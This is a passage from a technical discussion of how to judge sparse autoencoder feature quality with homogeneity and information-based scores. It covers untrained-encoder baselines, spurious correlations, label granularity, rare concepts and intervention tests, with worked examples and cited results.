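Adding whole groups of concepts raised normalised mutual information more for older models. With only the ImageNet classes as concepts, it was 47.7 for MoCo-v1 and 67.7 for MoCo-v3. Adding scenes raised it by 2.9 points for MoCo-v1 and 0.3 for MoCo-v3. Adding textures lowered it by 0.4 points for MoCo-v3. Extra knowledge can't raise the true uncertainty, so this drop must come from the predictor's error, and differences of a few tenths of a point between models mean little.

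Since the estimate of information rises with the number of clusters, Laina and colleagues require the same number for every model. They compared four models on a dataset of place photographs, using 500 and then 1,000 clusters. Normalised mutual information barely changed. For DeepCluster-v2 it rose from 58.1 to 58.3, while adjusted mutual information fell from 55.6 to 50.9. The four models ranked in the same order on normalised mutual information at both sizes, which is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of 1,000. However, fixing the number of clusters does not fix H(K), so the models' effective numbers of units may still differ.

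### Direction and number of units

The table sorts the measures by direction and states how far each comparison controlled the number of units.

| Direction | Study | Measure | Control of the number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features to concepts | Lim and colleagues | Label entropy of each latent's strongest images | Same number of reference images for every latent; one SAE, so no comparison of widths |
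| Features to concepts | Beattie and colleagues | Probe R, with purity and coverage | Partial: 16,384 for k-means and the SAEs, 256 for PCA |
| Features to concepts | Mencattini and colleagues | Normalized F1 of the best feature | Yes: 3,072 features, with the number active per patch matched |
| Concepts to features | Mencattini and colleagues | Region coherence of the whole code | Yes, as for normalized F1 |
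| Concepts to features | Yang and colleagues | Effective number of features per concept | No: six slots against a far larger set |
| Concepts to features | Laina and colleagues | Mutual information from reverse probing | Yes: the same number of clusters for every model, but not the same H(K) |

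## Checking what a high score means

A high homogeneity score can be misleading even after every correction for chance. The best first check is to compare it with the score of an untrained SAE. If the untrained SAE scores as well as the trained one, the high score is not evidence that training produced useful features.

### Information that was there before training

Shuffling the labels shows what latents would score if they were unrelated to the labels. But an untrained SAE's latents are still related to the inputs, because similar activations tend to switch on the same latents even when the weights are random.

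Suppose a model represents every dog by one arrow in a plane and every cat by another arrow at right angles to it. A random latent has a random direction and is active when that direction lies within 90 degrees of the input's arrow. Half of all directions lie within 90 degrees of exactly one arrow, so half of all random latents have a homogeneity of 1 for the species. Among ten random latents, the chance that at least one separates the species perfectly is 99.9%. Correcting for shuffled labels doesn't change this, because the model had separated dogs from cats before anyone attached an SAE. Real activations are noisier and have many more dimensions, so random latents do worse, but they can still beat shuffled labels by a wide margin.

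*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with three versions that keep one part at or near its random starting values. The Frozen Decoder never changes its decoder vectors. The Soft-Frozen Decoder keeps each vector's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The Frozen Encoder keeps its encoder directions fixed and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest entries across a batch of inputs, at layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only the latents most relevant to a concept, and guessing gives 0.50.

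| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs, and that current metrics therefore can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second claim is well supported, but "match" is too strong. Trained SAEs were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 one-sided tests, which covered three model layers and two types of SAE. The other nine tests are weak evidence of equality because there were only three runs per SAE.

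The Frozen Encoder is the relevant baseline for homogeneity, because the encoder alone determines which latents are active. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, so its units are not random. In the table, the Frozen Encoder's lead over guessing is 62% of the trained SAE's (0.138 against 0.221). The figure is 73% at layer 19 and 80% in Llama 3 8B. Random activation patterns thus account for most of the trained SAE's lead.

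The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. This matters for another result in the study, where a language model described each latent and then used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The average accuracy was 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder and 0.90 for the trained SAE, while only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

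To run this check on homogeneity, an evaluator can replace the trained encoder with a random one, keep the number of active latents and the assignment rule the same, and score both encoders on the same inputs. The random encoder may spread inputs over more or fewer units than the trained one, so the two should also have the same effective number of units.

Another comparison is to train the SAE normally but on a model with random weights, which shows how much the model's own training contributes to the score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the automatic interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar for trained and random models.

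Scores based on concept labels better distinguish SAEs trained on a trained network from those trained on a random one. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B and on the same network before any training. A classifier that used all the activations at the SAEs' layer was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so even a random network preserves much of the information in the text. The SAEs on the trained model did far better at sparse probing than those on the random model, which did about as well as reading single activations directly, or worse.

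*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the interpretable features of random models tend to respond to a single token rather than a general concept. The choice of labels therefore affects how hard the test is. For example, a latent that responds to the word "le" scores well on the label "French" but would not help identify "sarcastic" text.

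Klotz and colleagues applied the same kind of check to the metrics themselves. They compared SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds and of everyday scenes from COCO with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The F1 score of their coalitions (groups of up to three latents matched to an attribute) was clearly lower in both control conditions.

Three existing metrics did less well. The first measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, and it hardly changed. The second measures how well a predictor can relate latents to attributes, and it distinguished the conditions on COCO but not on birds. Klotz and colleagues averaged these two metrics over whole SAEs, although both are meant for single latents, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. The third measures whether inputs that are close in the original representation stay close in the SAE's code. It was higher for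 the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, which makes some sense because random projections tend to preserve distances.

An untrained SAE had a matching score above zero, and its score grew as the number of latents rose from 128 to 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score, and an evaluator can subtract an untrained SAE's homogeneity in the same way.

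A random latent that separates dogs from cats does determine the species, so its high score is not a problem for someone who wants to know only what the model's activations contain. The comparison with random latents matters when a paper credits the result to the SAE.

### Features that track something else

Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 200 of camels, all on sand. A latent for cows and a latent for grass are active on exactly the same photographs, and both have a homogeneity of 1. A balanced set, with 100 photographs of each combination of animal and background, separates the two latents. Replacing the animal in a photograph without changing the background also separates them.

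| What activates the latent | Homogeneity, original set | Homogeneity, balanced set | Balanced photographs where replacing the animal switches the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Cows on grass only | 1 | 0.31 | 50% |

Held-out photographs from the original collection would not reveal the problem, because they have the same correlation.

The correlation is rarely perfect in practice. If ten of the cows stand on sand and ten of the camels on grass, the grass latent has a homogeneity of 0.71. An evaluator who has labels for the background, B, can ask how much the unit adds once the background is known:

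$$1 - \frac{H(C|K,B)}{H(C|B)}$$

This ratio is 0 for the grass latent and 1 for the cow latent, but the result depends on only 20 unusual photographs. In the original 400 photographs, the background already determines the animal, so H(C|B) is 0 and the ratio is undefined. No analysis of those photographs can distinguish a cow latent from a grass latent.

Karvonen and colleagues built such a pair of sets from short biographies. Their biased set contains only male professors and female nurses, while the balanced set contains all four combinations. They train a classifier on the biased set, where it picks up both gender and profession, and then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero. Their score is the resulting gain in profession accuracy on the balanced set, divided by the gap between the original accuracy and that of a classifier trained directly on professions. If accuracy rises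 from 60% to 81%, and the directly trained classifier reaches 95%, the score is 21/35, or 0.6. Checking homogeneity only requires computing it on both sets and comparing the results.

Klotz and colleagues found that the four COCO images that most strongly activated their latent for "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball. They designed their paired-image test to catch such errors and made the pairs with an image editor. The bird set has 2,933 pairs, such as a solid breast changed to a spotted one. The COCO set has 2,534 pairs in which the editor removed an object.

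They call the test's score TAPAScore. For the attribute that the edit adds, a pair counts +1 if the coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The average over all pairs is Δ_add, and the same calculation for the attribute that the edit removes gives Δ_rem:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" coalition switches on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" coalition switches off 50 times and on 10 times. Then Δ_add is 0.55, Δ_rem is −0.40 and the score is 0.95 out of a maximum of 2. The maximum is 1 for COCO because the edits only remove objects. TAPAScore was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations on both datasets, the clearest separation of any metric in the study.

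TAPAScore and the matching score also changed differently with SAE size. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird representations, the matching score, after subtracting that of an untrained SAE, rose until 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the matching score improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off, while TAPAScore declined at larger sizes for three of the four SAE types. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are best.

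This tendency has exceptions. On COCO, Matryoshka SAEs got their best TAPAScore with 2,048 latents. The decline was milder with DINOv2, another image model, and on birds its Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest sizes. The tests also stop at 4,096 latents, well below the 16,000 or more that are common in SAEs for language models.

The edits are also flawed. In a blind review, people rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed. Coalitions for attributes that the editor was not supposed to change also changed state in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these off-target rates low, but they are high enough that reports of TAPAScore should always include them.

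A latent that detects grass will keep predicting cows as long as cows always stand on grass wherever the feature is used. That may be good enough for some uses, but it doesn't justify calling the latent a cow latent, and the prediction would fail for a cow on a beach.

### Labels that are too few or too coarse

Take eight equally common breeds, four of dogs and four of cats, with two long-haired and two short-haired breeds in each species. One SAE sorts the photographs by species and another sorts them by coat length. Their homogeneity depends entirely on which labels the annotators supplied:

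| Concept labels | H(C) | SAE that sorts by species | SAE that sorts by coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Coat length | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Breed | 3 bits | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Going from breeds to species triples the first SAE's score and reduces the second's to zero, although neither SAE has changed. To see why, let S be the species and C the breed. Since the breed determines the species,

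$$H(C|K) = H(S|K) + H(C|K,S)$$

The last term can't be negative, so merging labels never raises conditional entropy in bits. In the example, it falls from 2 bits to 0 for the first SAE and from 2 bits to 1 for the second. But merging also lowers H(C), from 3 bits to 1, so homogeneity can rise or fall.

A high score on a coarse list of concepts is therefore no reason to expect a high score on a finer one. If the labels form a hierarchy, an evaluator can report homogeneity at each level. The evaluator should also fix the list before looking at the features, because a list written while browsing them will favor the concepts they represent.

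The second SAE's zero for species shows the opposite risk, that a real distinction gets no credit. This is a serious limitation for SAEs in particular. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts researchers could not have specified in advance, such as what makes people click on a headline. A list written in advance tends to omit those concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests with labels examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

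The remedy is to show people the inputs in a low-scoring unit, ask what they have in common, label new inputs for that quality and score again. Klotz and colleagues found a case where this would help. Of the four images that most strongly activated their coalition for "orange upperparts", three were labelled negative because the orange was on the birds' underparts. With the label "orange plumage", all four would have counted as correct.

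Because homogeneity depends on the choice of labels, scores on one list of labels don't justify calling an SAE "more interpretable". This dependence isn't a problem for a report of "homogeneity for species", since that claim doesn't cover coats or breeds.

### Failures on rare concepts

Suppose 1,000 photographs show 490 cats, 490 dogs and 20 foxes. One unit holds all the cats, and the other holds all the dogs and foxes. H(C) is 1.121 bits, H(C|K) is 0.122 bits and homogeneity is 0.89, although neither unit separates the foxes from the dogs.

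Conditional entropy is an average over inputs, so it is possible to break it down by concept label as well as by unit:

$$H(C|K) = \sum_c p(c)\,s_c, \qquad s_c = -\sum_k p(k|c)\,\log_2 p(c|k)$$

Here $s_c$ is the average surprise at the label when the input has label *c* and the observer knows its unit. If the observer doesn't know the unit, the surprise is −log₂ *p(c)*.

| Concept | Photographs | Surprise without unit | Surprise with unit, $s_c$ | Contribution to H(C\|K) | Homogeneity as present or absent |
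|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 490 | 1.03 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 490 | 1.03 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.028 | 0.88 |
| Fox | 20 | 5.64 bits | 4.67 bits | 0.093 | 0.14 |

Foxes are 2% of the photographs but account for 77% of the remaining uncertainty. The last column scores each concept separately, and the unweighted average of those scores, 0.67, shows this problem more clearly than 0.89 does. Learning the unit can also increase the observer's surprise at a concept, if the concept's inputs land in units where it is rarer than in the whole collection.

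Each unit k contributes p(k)H(C|K=k) to the conditional entropy H(C|K). Here the cat unit contributes nothing and the other unit contributes all 0.122 bits. With thousands of units, sorting them by contribution shows which to inspect first. A large contribution can come from a small, badly mixed unit or from a large one with a few stray inputs, so the list should also give each unit's size.

SAEs seem prone to missing rare concepts. Klotz and colleagues looked for purple underparts, which few birds in their collection have, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched coalition showed them. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, but still reproduced 71% of the variance. The fourth,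 TopK, recovered 43% of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder vector pointed in nearly the same direction, so an SAE could fail this test and still have units that determine the concept.

Weighting concepts by frequency is right for someone who wants to guess the label of a randomly drawn input. Someone looking for a rare disease in medical scans needs a separate score for that disease, because the weighted average would mostly reflect more common concepts.

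### Whether the model uses the feature

A latent could be active on all French text and nothing else, in a model whose later layers multiply that latent's contribution by zero. Its homogeneity for "French" would be 1, but removing it would leave every output unchanged. Homogeneity depends only on labels and activations, so no version of it can show whether a latent affects the output. Testing that requires changing the latent and observing what the model does.

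TAPAScore changes the image and observes the latent. This shows what makes the feature active, but not how the feature affects the model's output, although Klotz and colleagues describe the score as causal.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, describe how to measure the effect of removing one latent. Let *D* be the decoder, *z* the code and *φ* the rest of the model, which turns activations into scores for every possible next token. The effect of latent *j* is

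$$\Delta_j = \varphi\big(D(z - z_j e_j)\big) - \varphi\big(D(z)\big)$$

where $z_j e_j$ is the code with everything except latent *j* set to zero. The comparison is with the SAE's reconstruction and not with the model's original activations, because otherwise the difference would include the reconstruction error.

Hoang and colleagues repeated this across many contexts for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Few latents changed the output in the same direction every time. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had somewhat orderly effects that usually spanned several directions. Latents involved in copying a word or following a rule from the prompt had scattered effects, as expected when the word to copy keeps changing. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning and a real effect without being a reliable way to steer the model.

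If removing a latent changes nothing, the model may still use the information that latent carried, since another latent may carry it too. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that changing a few latents can alter the model's behavior even when the concept is spread over many others.

RAVEL, a test in their benchmark, edits facts by replacing some of the latent values for one entity, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". It then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. A trained mask selects which values to replace. When Hoang and colleagues used this test, the masks for a city's country selected 12,900 latents in a ReLU SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE, each with about 65,000 latents. When a mask selects so many latents, success shows that the code as a whole allows the edit, but it is weak evidence about any single latent.

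Intervention scores therefore need random baselines as much as homogeneity scores do. On RAVEL, Korznikov and colleagues' trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.720 at layer 12. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.728, the Frozen Encoder 0.641 and the Frozen Decoder 0.554. At layer 19, the trained SAE and all the frozen versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished them.

Whether an evaluator needs to intervene on the model depends on the claim. A monitor that flags French text works as long as the latent determines the label, even if the model never uses the latent. But to show that the latent causes the model to answer in French, an evaluator has to remove it and see whether the answers change.
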